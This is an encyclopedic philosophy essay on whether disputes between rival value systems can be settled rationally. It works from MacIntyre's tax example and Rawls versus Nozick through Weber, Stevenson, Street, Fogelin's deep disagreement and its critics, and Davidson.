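# Can conflicts between rival value systems be resolved rationally, or does each system validate itself?

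## What it means for a value system to set its own standards of success

A value system is a connected set of values, principles and priorities by which a person or a society judges actions and institutions. People with rival value systems disagree about what to do, and many also disagree about what counts as doing well. Each system has its own criterion of success, the standard its holders use to judge whether an action, a policy or a society has turned out well. For example, one person may judge a country by the security of its property and another by the condition of its poor. They can agree on every figure about that country and still reach opposite verdicts. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasons and evidence can settle such a conflict. Some think each person must in the end simply choose. Others try to build on what the rivals already share, or to test the rival values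 by living under them.

### A, B and the tax bill

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher, illustrated the problem with two voters in chapter 17 of *After Virtue* (1981). A might be a shopkeeper, a policeman or a builder. He has struggled to save for a small house, his children's college and his parents' medical care, and rising taxes now threaten all three. He believes that he has a right to what he acquired legitimately and that nobody may take it from him. B might be a social worker or might live on inherited money. B is struck by how arbitrarily wealth and opportunity are distributed, and by how little the poor can do about it when they have so little power. B thinks that every inequality needs a justification, and that the only acceptable one is that it improves the condition of the poor. B concludes that justice requires redistributive taxes to pay for welfare. MacIntyre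 drew on the tax debates he had been following at the time in California and New Jersey.

A, a market-liberal, holds that a just order protects property and voluntary exchange and leaves distribution largely to them. B, an egalitarian, holds that a just order must meet needs and limit or justify inequalities of income, wealth and opportunity. Two Harvard philosophers had recently worked out a theory for each position.

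A's theory comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). A person is entitled to a holding if and only if he acquired it justly when nobody owned it or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what he holds under it. A principle of rectification governs how to correct violations of the rules of acquisition and transfer. The theory rests on individual rights, which Nozick treats as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a better society.

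B's theory comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and has two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that is compatible with similar liberty for all. Under the second, social and economic inequalities are just only if they work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (the difference principle), consistently with fair saving for later generations, and are attached to offices and positions "open to all under conditions of fair equality of ...". Gilabert (2015) explains in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* that Rawls puts basic liberties before fair opportunity, and fair opportunity before the difference principle, so no economic gain can justify a loss of basic liberty. The basic liberties include the right to personal property, such as A's house, but not to private ownership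 of the means of production, such as his shop.

A therefore holds that entitlement limits how far anyone may redistribute, and that justice requires tolerating any great inequality that results. B holds that fair distribution limits what anyone may acquire and keep, and that justice requires tolerating some interference with holdings that people had thought secure. MacIntyre remarks that under either principle, justice for some people means a loss for others.

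MacIntyre thinks that Nozick's conclusions follow from his premise about rights, and Rawls's from a suitably fair choice of principles, so he traces their conflict to their starting points. A claim of entitlement depends on how a person came by something in the past, while a claim of need depends on what a person lacks now. When two people disagree over the same sum of money, one will point out that he earned it and the other that someone else needs it more. MacIntyre finds no rule in a pluralist culture for deciding how much need outweighs how much earning. He calls the two claims incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for ranking them.

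Incommensurability is easy to confuse with relativism, the view that value judgments are true or justified only relative to some system, with no system privileged. It also differs from value pluralism, the view (associated above all with Isaiah Berlin) that there are several genuine basic values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. A pluralist can say that liberty and equality really are good, for everybody. MacIntyre is not a relativist either. In *What More Needs to Be Said?* (2008), a reply to his critics, he holds that human beings have an end by nature, and that questions about how to act therefore have true or false answers. He criticizes a culture that has lost the means of finding those answers, and he tries to recover those means with his theory of traditions. He also doesn't regard A's premise and B's as equally good. He thinks the objections to inalienable rights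 are overwhelming, though he spends little time on them; the introduction to Tom Angier's edited collection *MacIntyre's After Virtue at 40* describes the book's handling of rights as brusque.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Three people, here called X, Y and Z, could have any of three sets of incomes.

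| Distribution | X | Y | Z | Total | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

A utilitarian who wants the largest total picks D2. Someone who wants the smallest gaps picks D1, and so does someone who applies the difference principle, since the worst-off person gets 9 there and less elsewhere. On Nozick's view nobody should pick yet, because the table leaves out how the incomes arose. Suppose that in D2 X is Y's slave and Z is the overseer, that in D1 X is free except for one week of forced work a month, and that in D3 X is entirely free. This history is a problem for anyone who judges by the figures alone. It is less of a problem for Rawls than it may seem, because freedom of the person is one of his basic liberties and comes before any gain in income. If told about the slavery, Rawls would have to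 reject D1 and D2, as Nozick would, though by a different criterion.

Rawls and Nozick even share a premise, since both object to utilitarianism on the ground that persons are separate. It can make sense for me to accept some pain now for a greater benefit later, but it does not follow that I should bear a loss so that you can have a greater benefit, since yours is a different life. Rawls infers that the right principles are those that separate persons would all agree to under suitable conditions. Nozick infers that nobody may impose sacrifices on some people for any social good, including a fairer distribution. They seem to disagree about what follows from their shared premise, which is a better position to argue from than MacIntyre's picture suggests. MacIntyre could answer that neither inference follows by logic alone, and that each man relies on the commitment in dispute to draw it.

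A and B also both appeal to desert when A says that he deserves what he worked for and B says that the poor do not deserve their poverty. Nozick's theory relies on valid title to what people hold instead of desert, while Rawls replaces desert with the legitimate expectations that people form under just rules. MacIntyre regards desert as a remnant of an older, Aristotelian idea of justice, which makes sense only in a community that agrees about its common good. On his view, A and B are closer to each other than they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains that he places both liberals and conservatives, in the everyday American sense, under the heading of "modern liberal individualism", because both take the autonomous individual as the unit of society.

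### Four things a tax dispute can be about

If A and B disagree over the claim "This tax is unfair," what would help them depends on why they disagree.

A and B may disagree about facts. A says that the tax will close shops in his street, and B says that it will not. Counting the shops before and after the tax, and comparing the change with a similar street elsewhere, would largely settle the question. Research can also inform larger factual questions. MacIntyre quotes the economist Martin Ravallion, who wrote in 1997 that at any positive rate of growth, income poverty falls more slowly where inequality was initially higher. People can test that finding without first agreeing on what justice is.

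A and B may disagree about means. Suppose both want children from poor families to attend the local college. A would let parents deduct the fees from their taxable income, and B would raise taxes to fund grants. A deduction is worth little to a family that pays little tax. If B points this out, A may change his mind about the deduction without giving up any principle.

A and B may share the same values but weigh them differently. Both want people to keep what they earn and both want to relieve hardship, but A would stop at a top tax rate of 30 per cent and B at 50. Better figures could show how much hardship each further percentage point relieves, but they would not settle how much relief justifies the increase.

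Or they may disagree about ultimate criteria. A thinks the tax takes what is his and so wrongs him, however well the government spends the money. Nozick defended a strong version of this view, arguing that taking the results of someone's labour amounts to taking hours from him and makes the takers part-owners of him. B thinks that what counts as A's depends on a system of rules, including taxes, and that the system must be fair to everyone. Revenue forecasts don't bear on this disagreement, because A and B differ over what a forecast would have to show.

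Most real disputes over taxes contain some of each, and a change in one part can change another. B accepts an inequality if it improves the condition of the poor, for instance through economic growth. If A could show that low taxes do more for the poor over time than welfare payments do, B's own principle would require B to vote for low taxes. If A's case rests on entitlement alone, however, evidence that welfare payments work would give him no reason of justice to pay for them.

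### Weak and strong self-validation

The charge that value systems validate themselves can mean two things. A value system is weakly self-validating if its results come out well by its own criteria. For example, a market liberal may judge a country successful because it has secure property and brisk trade, while an egalitarian may judge another successful because it has little inequality and no hunger. Nothing is wrong with this, since people whose society did badly by their own criteria would have reason to worry. A value system is strongly self-validating if no possible result could count as failure by its own criteria. This is a problem, at least if its holders offer their results as evidence for it.

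A value system can meet its own standards (weak self-validation) without having standards it could never fail (strong self-validation). A market-liberal might defend low taxes by promising that growth will reach the poor. If growth does reach them in a good decade, the system passes its own test. But if output doubles over thirty years while the incomes of the poorest fifth stay flat, the promise has failed, and the market-liberal can see this without relying on any egalitarian ideas. A different market-liberal asks only that the state and everyone else respect rights, and makes no promise about the poor. He may respond to the same thirty years with pity and give to charity, but he need not admit any failure of justice.

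Nozick's system is not strongly self-validating, because a society full of theft fails its test, and a society with a great deal of theft in its past may fail too. MacIntyre raises this point against him. Many of today's owners inherited from people who took the common lands of England, much of Ireland, or North America from its first inhabitants, and if a good title must go back to a just acquisition, few titles are good. Nozick had seen the difficulty. At the end of his chapter on distributive justice, he grants that until someone has worked out what correcting past injustice requires in a given society, nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments there, unless the need for correction clearly could not justify it. He thinks bringing in "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but that past wrongs might be great enough to call for a larger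 state in the short run. As a rough rule for making amends, he suggests organising society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible, though he adds that this example might well be implausible. The rule is very nearly the difference principle, even though he reaches it from a theory of entitlement.

Nozick's theory includes a second test, which he adapted from John Locke, that people's acquisitions must not leave anyone else worse off on balance without compensation. Nozick was confident that free markets pass because they tend to make nearly everyone who takes part better off, an empirical claim that could be false. But the test is lenient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never specified the baseline carefully, and it must be something like how well a person would have lived if all natural resources had stayed in common. A market society could meet that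 baseline and still contain a good deal of misery. A value system can therefore set a test that it could fail but is unlikely to.

A few doctrines are strongly self-validating because of their content. If "just" means whatever the market produces, the market cannot produce an injustice. More often, a system becomes strongly self-validating because of how people hold it. A market liberal might answer every report of lasting poverty by saying that the market was not free enough, and would say so however free it became. An egalitarian might likewise blame every shortage on leftover privilege. Either explanation may be true in a given case, but the system becomes strongly self-validating when its holder cannot describe any result that would make them withdraw the explanation.

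### Four senses of rational resolution

Resolving a dispute rationally means settling it by reasons and evidence rather than by force, manipulation or chance. But people who say that A and B can or cannot do this have had at least four different outcomes in mind.

The most ambitious standard for settling a moral dispute is an argument that any reasoner must accept, whatever they value. MacIntyre's complaint in *After Virtue* that moral debate lacks "unassailable criteria" suggests that he wanted such an argument. Chappell (2008), in *Utopias and the Art of the Possible*, follows the philosopher Stephen Mulhall in asking why anyone should want one. An astronomer can show that the moon has mountains by methods that only an incompetent would reject, but in ethics a person can always dispute the calculation or decline to calculate at all. Chappell also doubts that earlier ages did any better.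 In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates and Callicles disagree about whether pleasure is the good, and just as much about what would count as a good argument on the question. MacIntyre answers that the modern case is peculiar because people now argue as though an impersonal standard existed, while plainly having no hope of moving their opponents by argument. He may be right about modern debate, but that does not make it sensible to demand a compelling proof. Rawls did not claim to have one or expect to convince everyone, and he rested his principles on the mutual support of many considerations rather than on self-evident truths.

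A more modest aim is to give each party reasons that he can accept by his own standards. Nozick's most famous argument does this. It lets the egalitarian choose whatever distribution he thinks just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which gives Chamberlain $250,000 and upsets the chosen distribution. Yet everyone held the money justly and gave it freely, so Nozick asks how the result could be unjust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, this argument starts from premises the egalitarian has already granted, so it does not deserve MacIntyre's objection that Nozick begs the question when he appeals to liberty against all redistribution. Rawls had an answer in the same style. His principles apply to the basic institutions of a society, not to individual transactions. Chamberlain is entitled to the income he earns under publicly known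 rules, and if those rules include a 70 per cent tax on such a windfall, the tax takes nothing that was ever due to him. Nozick's defenders reply that the rules cannot stay fixed, because an economy keeps changing and a government that wants the worst off to do as well as possible must keep changing the taxes, sometimes in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Neither side has won this exchange, but the egalitarian has had to say whether justice concerns holdings or institutions, and the market-liberal has had to explain what is wrong with a tax that everyone knew about in advance.

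One can also try to justify an answer to an impartial third party, as Rawls does with his "veil of ignorance". He imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. His example closely resembles the dispute between A and B. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that welfare taxes are unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, neither can tailor the principle to himself. MacIntyre objects that nobody is ever behind such a veil, and that whatever people would choose there would not refute Nozick's premise about rights. The first objection is weak, because Rawls offers the veil as a way to picture limits on fair argument that he thinks his readers already accept. The second is harder to answer, because A will say that his having earned the money is exactly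 what a fair judge should consider, not an accident of birth to be ignored.

In *Justice as Fairness Modified*, a dissertation replying to MacIntyre, Gillis proposes another way for a judge to decide. Gillis argues that the dispute between Rawls and Nozick can be resolved rationally because Rawls's theory fits better with people's other beliefs, moral and non-moral, once they have adjusted their principles and judgments to one another. That better fit would count as progress even without a proof. The result depends heavily on whose beliefs are included, since A's convictions about earning and owning are among the beliefs that a theory of justice has to fit.

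Finally, A and B might agree on what to do without agreeing on why. MacIntyre allows that this can happen without any effort in a rich enough society. As long as B's programmes do not threaten A's house or his children's college, the two may vote for the same party, and one person may even hold both views. Such agreement lasts until one man's plans have to give way to the other's. Rawls later sought a more stable agreement in an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different moral or religious reasons. Nozick's remarks on rectification suggest how far apart those reasons could be. A could vote for a tax as restitution for stolen land and B could vote for it as relief of need, without agreeing on what makes it just.

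## The case that no rational resolution is possible

A and B could vote for the same tax and still be unable to show each other who is right about justice. Some philosophers and social theorists think nobody could show this, however patient and well informed A and B were. The most general argument for this view is a regress.

### The regress argument

Suppose a judge wants to prove that one value system is better than another. The argument that the judge cannot do this has five steps.

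1. To rank the two systems, the judge needs a criterion.
2. The criterion belongs either to one of the two systems or to a third.
3. If it belongs to one of the two, the judge begs the question, because holders of the other system reject the criterion or give it less weight.
4. If it belongs to a third system, the judge must show that this system deserves to decide the matter. That takes a further criterion, and the same choice arises again.
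5. A defence that assumes its conclusion, or that never ends, gives no reason to anyone who did not already have one.

So nobody can show by reasoning that one system is better. A wins if the judge ranks the two systems by how well they protect legitimate titles, and B wins if the judge ranks them by the condition of the worst off. The judge might propose total happiness as a neutral measure, but would then have to defend utilitarianism against both of them. A will object that it would let the state take his house whenever someone else would enjoy it more, and B will object that it would let the poor keep losing as long as others gained more.

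The ancient Greek sceptics used an argument of this form against knowledge of every kind, and it works as well against factual inquiry as against morals. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Michael Lynch's definition of a deep disagreement about methods of inquiry. The parties share the goal of finding the truth but trust different methods, accept no further principle that would decide between them, and can each defend their own method only by relying on it. A creationist who dates the Earth from the Bible and a geologist who dates it from rocks may be in this position. The geologist cannot show that observation and inference are reliable without observing and inferring. Yet few people conclude that the age of the Earth is a matter of choice. Anyone who draws that conclusion about justice needs a reason, beyond the regress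 argument, for treating justice differently.

Step 2 also has a gap, because a criterion may belong to both systems. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, says that in ordinary arguments, if a listener challenges a premise, the speaker offers another premise to support it, and "on pain of regress" the two must at some point accept something without further support. Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, makes the same point about evidence. People can back up their evidence with more evidence, but the chain must eventually reach something they agreed on at the start. If A and B share such a starting point, their regress stops there. A sceptic may still doubt it, but A and B need not satisfy the sceptic to settle their own dispute.

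So the regress argument rules out a proof that would compel every reasoner, whatever their values. It rules out a resolution between two people only if they share no criterion that bears on their dispute. The more interesting arguments are those for thinking that people sometimes share no such criterion.

### Weber's warring gods

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known statement of this view in *Science as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture to students in Munich. He argued that no professor can plead for a political or moral stand in the name of science, a word that in German also covers history and economics. His deepest reason was that the "value spheres" of the world, such as religion, art, morality and the pursuit of truth, conflict irreconcilably. A thing can be holy because it is not beautiful. A poem can be beautiful in the very respect in which it is wicked, as in Baudelaire's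 *Fleurs du mal*, and a truth may be neither beautiful nor holy nor good. Weber compared modern people to the Greeks, who sacrificed at one time to Aphrodite and at another to Apollo. He thought that the old gods had become impersonal forces which still fight for power over our lives, and that science cannot be used to decide between them.

Weber's clearest example is the Sermon on the Mount, which teaches people not to resist evil and to turn the other cheek. By a worldly standard this is undignified, because a person who fails to resist evil shares the responsibility when it prevails. Weber doubted that anyone could refute the Sermon scientifically. Conduct that is right by one standard is wrong by the other, and he held that each person must choose which standard to worship and which to treat as the devil.

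Weber's examples from art and religion support less than he concluded from them. They show that there are several values and that something can satisfy one while violating another. A reader can find a poem both beautiful and wicked without being in any dispute, at least until someone proposes banning it. Weber would need a further argument to show that the decision about the ban must be made without rational grounds, and he mostly asserts this. The Sermon on the Mount is a better example because it concerns what to do. But Weber acknowledges that even there Christians made compromises and relative judgments when faced with the realities of life. People who hold the Sermon sacred have taken worldly objections to it seriously and tried to answer them, which they would be unlikely to do if those objections rested on values that had no claim on them.

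Weber thought that inquiry could still help in such conflicts. He thought a teacher's first task was to make students recognise facts that were inconvenient for their own party's opinions. He said there were such facts for every party's opinions, including his own. A teacher can also work out what means a given end requires. If B wants every child to have an equally good education, for instance, a study might find that this is impossible while parents are free to spend what they like on private tuition. B must then either give up the end or accept a restriction that B may dislike. A teacher can point out side effects, too. If A wants to abolish taxes on inheritance, he may have to accept that children's starting points will become more unequal with each generation.

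Finally, a philosopher can show which ultimate positions a practical stand can and cannot follow from. Suppose A opposes welfare payments because he believes nobody may take his earnings for another person's benefit, but supports a tax-funded subsidy for small shops. His principle rules out the subsidy too, so he has to give up one of these opinions or find a different principle. Weber thought a teacher who led a student to explain to himself the meaning of his own conduct was serving "moral" forces. But the teacher can only confront the student with the choice.

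Rational argument can do more than Weber's talk of gods and devils suggests. People often abandon a policy on rational grounds when they find that it requires means they abhor or contradicts something else they believe. Weber's pessimism applies only to the disagreements that remain when both sides know the facts, accept the means and side effects, and are consistent.

He extended this view to science itself. No science, he said, can prove its worth to someone who rejects its presuppositions. Medicine presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, and cannot establish whether a life is worth living. Weber thought a devout Catholic and a Freemason would never evaluate the history of the church alike. He asked the Catholic to grant only that anyone who explains the rise of Christianity without miracles has to explain it the way a historian does. This gives Weber an answer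 to the objection that the regress would also undermine geology. Anyone who wants to know the age of the Earth on the evidence of rocks has to accept the geologist's findings, but whether to want that is up to the individual. The answer is consistent, but it leaves moral convictions no worse off than the conviction that truth is worth seeking, which Weber held firmly.

### When nobody is wrong about the facts

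The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained why a dispute might survive agreement on all the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he distinguished two kinds of moral disagreement, in belief and in attitude. People disagree in belief when they think different things are true, and in attitude when one is for something and the other is against it. His example was a wage dispute in which the union's representative says that the workers ought to get more and the company's representative says that they ought not. They may hold different beliefs about the cost of living or what the company can afford, but they also want different things, and each wants to change the other's attitude.

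Moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but Stevenson thought that attitudes dominate. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary* of his essay on ethical disagreement explains that attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant and when the conflict is over. The cost of living matters in the wage dispute only because somebody cares how the workers live. If the company decides to raise wages while still rejecting the union's figures, the dispute about wages is over. The two sides might also agree on every figure and still disagree about the raise. Scientific methods can normally settle the disagreement in belief, and this often changes attitudes as well, but nothing guarantees that it will.

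Stevenson's distinction explains how a dispute could continue after both sides agree on the facts, but it does not establish how often this happens. Anyone who thinks that moral claims are true or false can also object that two sides who agree on all the figures still disagree in belief, because one believes that the workers deserve more and the other does not. On that view, Stevenson would have shown only that economic facts are not enough to settle a moral question. Attitudes can also be criticized. The company's representative may resent paying for the workers' bad luck while expecting the government to pay for the company's, and the union can challenge that inconsistency.

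The philosopher Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), discusses cases in which this kind of criticism fails too. She calls the people in these cases ideally coherent eccentrics. They make no mistake of fact or logic, and their values fit together perfectly, but those values strike the rest of us as monstrous or absurd. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula, an example Allan Gibbard had earlier used in a similar way. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what suffering is like, plans carefully, and has no pity that an opponent could appeal to.

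Another is a man invented by Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thought him plainly irrational, since the name of the day has nothing to do with how much the operation hurts. Street replies that the story needs more detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post critical of her, she first supposes that the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged. His earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self, whom they deliberately make suffer. That looks irrational, but perhaps because of this inner conflict. She also supposes that he does not mind the pain even when Tuesday comes. In that case his choice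 of day makes sense for someone with his unusual psychology, and it is harder to say what mistake he has made.

Street concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people. The rest of us would still have every reason to stop him, but he would not share those reasons. Her opponents think this implication about Caligula refutes her theory. For Parfit, the fact that an act will cause agony counts against it for everyone, including those who do not care. The example cannot settle the dispute, because each side describes Caligula in its own way. Both can agree, however, that his values are consistent and he has overlooked no facts. Pointing out inconvenient facts and contradictions, which is all Weber thought a teacher could offer, would therefore not change his mind.

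Philosophers stipulate that Caligula is coherent, but actual market-liberals and egalitarians like A and B have only half worked out their own convictions, some of which conflict. A insists on keeping what he earned, but he also pays for his parents' medical care and would probably not want his neighbour's parents to go without. An opponent can argue from such conflicts. Street's cases show that coherence and knowledge do not by themselves pick out one set of values, and that a dispute no argument could resolve is therefore possible, but they are no evidence that the dispute over taxes is of this kind.

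### Arguing without a shared background

Robert Fogelin, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that argument cannot resolve some actual public disputes. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) begins with two people in a car. The driver says he is taking a certain road so that he can pick up the fish last. His companion replies that they should go to the supermarket last or the ice cream will melt. They can argue about this because they both know the local roads and both prefer fresh fish to rotten fish and frozen ice cream to melted, though neither has to say so. Such arguments also rely on shared ways of settling disputes. If two baseball fans disagree about how many triples a player hit last year, they look it up, and arguing with someone who will not accept the record book is a waste of time.

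Fogelin calls an argument normal when the people arguing share a background of beliefs, preferences and procedures. Even the insults people use in arguments rely on this background. Calling someone pig-headed accuses him of resisting reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. Fogelin holds that argument becomes impossible to the extent that the shared background is missing. People may go on using words like "prove" and "therefore", but they are appealing to common ground they do not have.

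He calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the commitments that the parties normally take for granted when they argue about other things. A disagreement is not deep merely because it is heated or because somebody is stubborn. Two people may be unbiased, consistent and precise, and still disagree deeply after they have agreed on the facts and answered all the ordinary criticisms. If they try to discuss the framework propositions themselves, they find that each one belongs to a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support one another.

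Fogelin's two main examples are abortion and affirmative action by quota. Opponents of quotas argue that they are unfair to individuals because they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice, miss others who did, and burden some who never gained from discrimination. Supporters reply that white people discriminated against black people as a group, so the black minority has a claim as a group against the white majority. Both sides may accept the same history and statistics, but opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin admits that he sees no way to decide between these assumptions. He quotes from *On Certainty*, where Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Wittgenstein wrote that we could give them reasons, but "at the end of reasons comes persuasion."

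In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) separates two arguments that readers have found in Fogelin's short paper. According to the first, deep disagreements are clashes between framework propositions, and the nature of these propositions prevents reasoning from settling such clashes. According to the second, some people are committed to such different frameworks that they lack the substantial common ground needed to resolve their differences by reasoning. The distinction matters because the best replies to one argument do not refute the other.

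#### Feldman on suspending judgment

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), the epistemologist Richard Feldman argues against the idea that framework propositions are immovable. He imagines two people who disagree about which team won the 1955 World Series because they consulted equally trusted encyclopedias that give different answers. Until they learn which book is wrong, both should suspend judgment. Feldman says this resolves their disagreement, because they no longer believe different things, though it doesn't resolve the issue of which team won.

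Feldman thinks the same holds for "groups have moral standing". A person's evidence, in the widest sense, supports this proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and the person should believe it, reject it or suspend judgment accordingly. Feldman considers three ways to escape this conclusion. First, the two sides might have private evidence that they cannot share, but he finds it hard to imagine what that could be, and each side could at least report having it. Second, there might be more than one reasonable response to the same evidence. In that case, he says, people who recognise this should think both views acceptable, and it is no longer clear what they disagree about. Third, framework propositions might be beyond rational assessment. But then nobody would have grounds for thinking their own framework correct, and both sides should again suspend judgment.

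Feldman is right that a fundamental proposition can still be criticized. People do change their minds about the moral standing of groups after hearing arguments. But Henderson objects that Feldman makes resolution too easy. If one person believes a claim, the other denies it, and both retreat to "either it is true or it is not", their consensus has no content. Fogelin wanted to know whether argument could increase what the parties agree on and bring them to common ground on the matter in dispute.

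The objection is especially strong where people have to act. If A and B both suspend judgment on whether A is entitled to everything he earns, they no longer disagree about it, but the government must still set a tax rate, even if that rate is zero. Feldman admits that governments have to adopt policies whether or not the evidence settles anything. His remedy of suspending judgment also suits beliefs better than attitudes. Fogelin added in a note that deep disagreements can arise from different scales of preference as well as from different beliefs. Two baseball fans can stop believing that their team won, but it is less clear what it would mean for A to suspend his wish to keep his house.

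#### Lugg on making common ground

In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986), Andrew Lugg of the University of Ottawa replied to the other argument, about common ground. He contended that Fogelin had the order backwards, because people move towards shared beliefs by arguing and need not hold them all at the start. A speaker can bring out hidden strengths in his own view and hidden weaknesses in his opponent's, and may discover faults in his own beliefs. Lugg agreed that nobody could settle the quarrel over quotas when he was writing. But he thought someone might later find arguments that do not depend on whether groups have rights, and he believed the two sides had already moved noticeably towards a position both could live with. He also pointed out that people on both sides of the quota and abortion debates do argue, sometimes at a very high level, which would be strange if the conditions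 for argument were missing.

Davson-Galle regards this as a promissory note. He asks how a speaker can reveal a weakness in someone's view without relying on something that person already accepts. He imagines that Jill says people should not be equal before the law because they differ in intelligence and literacy. Jack answers that she has confused equal rights with equal abilities. If she already had the distinction and was careless, or if Jack can lead her to it from the way she uses words elsewhere, he has persuaded her rationally. If nothing in her beliefs leads to it, he can only put her in a situation where she comes to accept it without argument. Davson-Galle counts this as non-rational groundwork and compares it both to a religious conversion and to raising a blind so that someone can see that it is raining. He adds that a single proposition of this kind can make a dispute irresolvable,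 even between people who do not differ over a whole system of beliefs.

Davson-Galle's comparisons to conversion and to raising a blind are not alike, because someone who looks out of the window and sees rain has an excellent reason to believe it is raining, although nobody has argued for it. The philosopher Larry Wright distinguishes Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve certain disputes, from his radical claim, that they cannot be resolved rationally at all. Davson-Galle makes a good case for the modest claim. The radical claim would follow only if conversion were the sole alternative when argument cannot settle a dispute about values, with nothing comparable to looking out of the window. Those who propose to test values by living under them deny that conversion is the only alternative.

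Another reply is that argument can work with less shared background than Fogelin supposed. Phillips (2008) holds in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument* that people need to share certain procedural commitments and skills, not beliefs about the topic. On this view, A and B could argue usefully as long as each answers the other's objections and gives up a position when he finds a contradiction in it. That would keep the argument going and might well narrow the dispute, but good procedure alone does not supply a premise for deciding how much need outweighs how much earning.

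Henderson observes that Fogelin's claim is a matter of degree, and that Fogelin may have meant that rational resolution is impossible in practice, not in principle. The claim is much easier to believe on this reading. Arguments do get harder as people share less, and some people may well share too little to make progress. But this is now a claim about the circumstances of particular pairs of people, and it could stop being true of them within ten years.

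### Dropping the word "deep"

Melchior proposes to replace talk of deep disagreement with talk of rationally irresolvable disagreement, which he can define without framework propositions or forms of life. He distinguishes people who are objectively rational, who believe what the evidence in fact supports, from those who are subjectively rational, who believe what they think it supports. If no proper method could settle a question, two objectively rational people who shared their evidence would suspend judgment, so they would not go on disagreeing. A disagreement between honest and careful people can last only if they have no available method that both consider a proper way to find out the answer.

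The creationist and the geologist illustrate the definition. In the usual story, one trusts the Bible, the other trusts geology, and neither will accept the other's source. Melchior makes three slight changes to it. The creationist might accept that one geological method can override the Bible, the geologist might accept that one biblical passage can override the geological evidence, or both might agree to believe a religious leader who is also a trained geologist. In each version they can settle the matter, although their general outlooks are nearly as far apart as before.

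This is an advance because it replaces a vague question about depth with one that people can investigate. If there were a study or procedure whose verdict A and B would both accept, their dispute would be resolvable in Melchior's sense, however fundamental its subject. He also separates disputes that nobody can resolve yet from those that no method will ever resolve, and Fogelin's pessimism about quotas fits the first kind at least as well as the second. Melchior later recommended giving up the term "deep disagreement" because writers use it both for disagreements that are hard to resolve and for disagreements about profound subjects. He thinks Fogelin's own examples are intuitively of the second sort.

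Melchior's definition, however, holds fixed what the parties currently believe about good reasoning. A disagreement therefore counts as irresolvable even if one party would come to agree with the other after growing used to their culture and learning its standards. Lugg hoped that people would revise their standards in the course of arguing. Defining the term this way is reasonable, but it is not evidence that such revision does not happen or is never rational.

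### Could two people disagree about everything?

If the common-ground argument needs people who share very little, it may matter how little people can share. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought there was a limit. His *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) examines the idea that different peoples or periods organise experience with concepts so different that what is real for one is not real for another. Davidson remarks that those who believe this tend to explain the alien scheme in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, used English to tell his readers what the Hopi language supposedly could not share with English. Davidson adds that talk of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common system of coordinates on which to place them.

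Davidson starts by linking schemes to languages. If two people can translate each other's languages, they can share a scheme, so people with wholly different schemes would have languages that nobody could translate into each other. But we could hardly credit a creature with the fine-grained beliefs that speech requires unless we could translate its words. Any evidence that its noises were untranslatable would therefore also be evidence that they were not speech. A chain of languages doesn't avoid this problem. If a visitor from Saturn translated Plutonian into Saturnian, and we translated Saturnian into English, we would still have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating.

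Davidson then turns to cases in which translation fails only in part. An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what he believes has to work out both together, and can begin only by assuming that the speaker is right about most ordinary things. We can therefore make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. In later papers Davidson extended this reasoning to values, arguing that we could not understand what other people want unless we found much of it worth wanting. We can recognise even Caligula as someone who enjoys cruelty only if he also eats, makes plans, prefers success to failure and knows what hurts.

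*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of lecture notes from Georgetown University, suggests that Davidson confuses whether we could have reason to believe that a community speaks a language with whether it does speak one. There might be minds that we could never recognise as minds. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't support pessimism about moral argument, because the two sides of a dispute must know that they disagree, and we could not know that we disagree with a mind we can't recognise.

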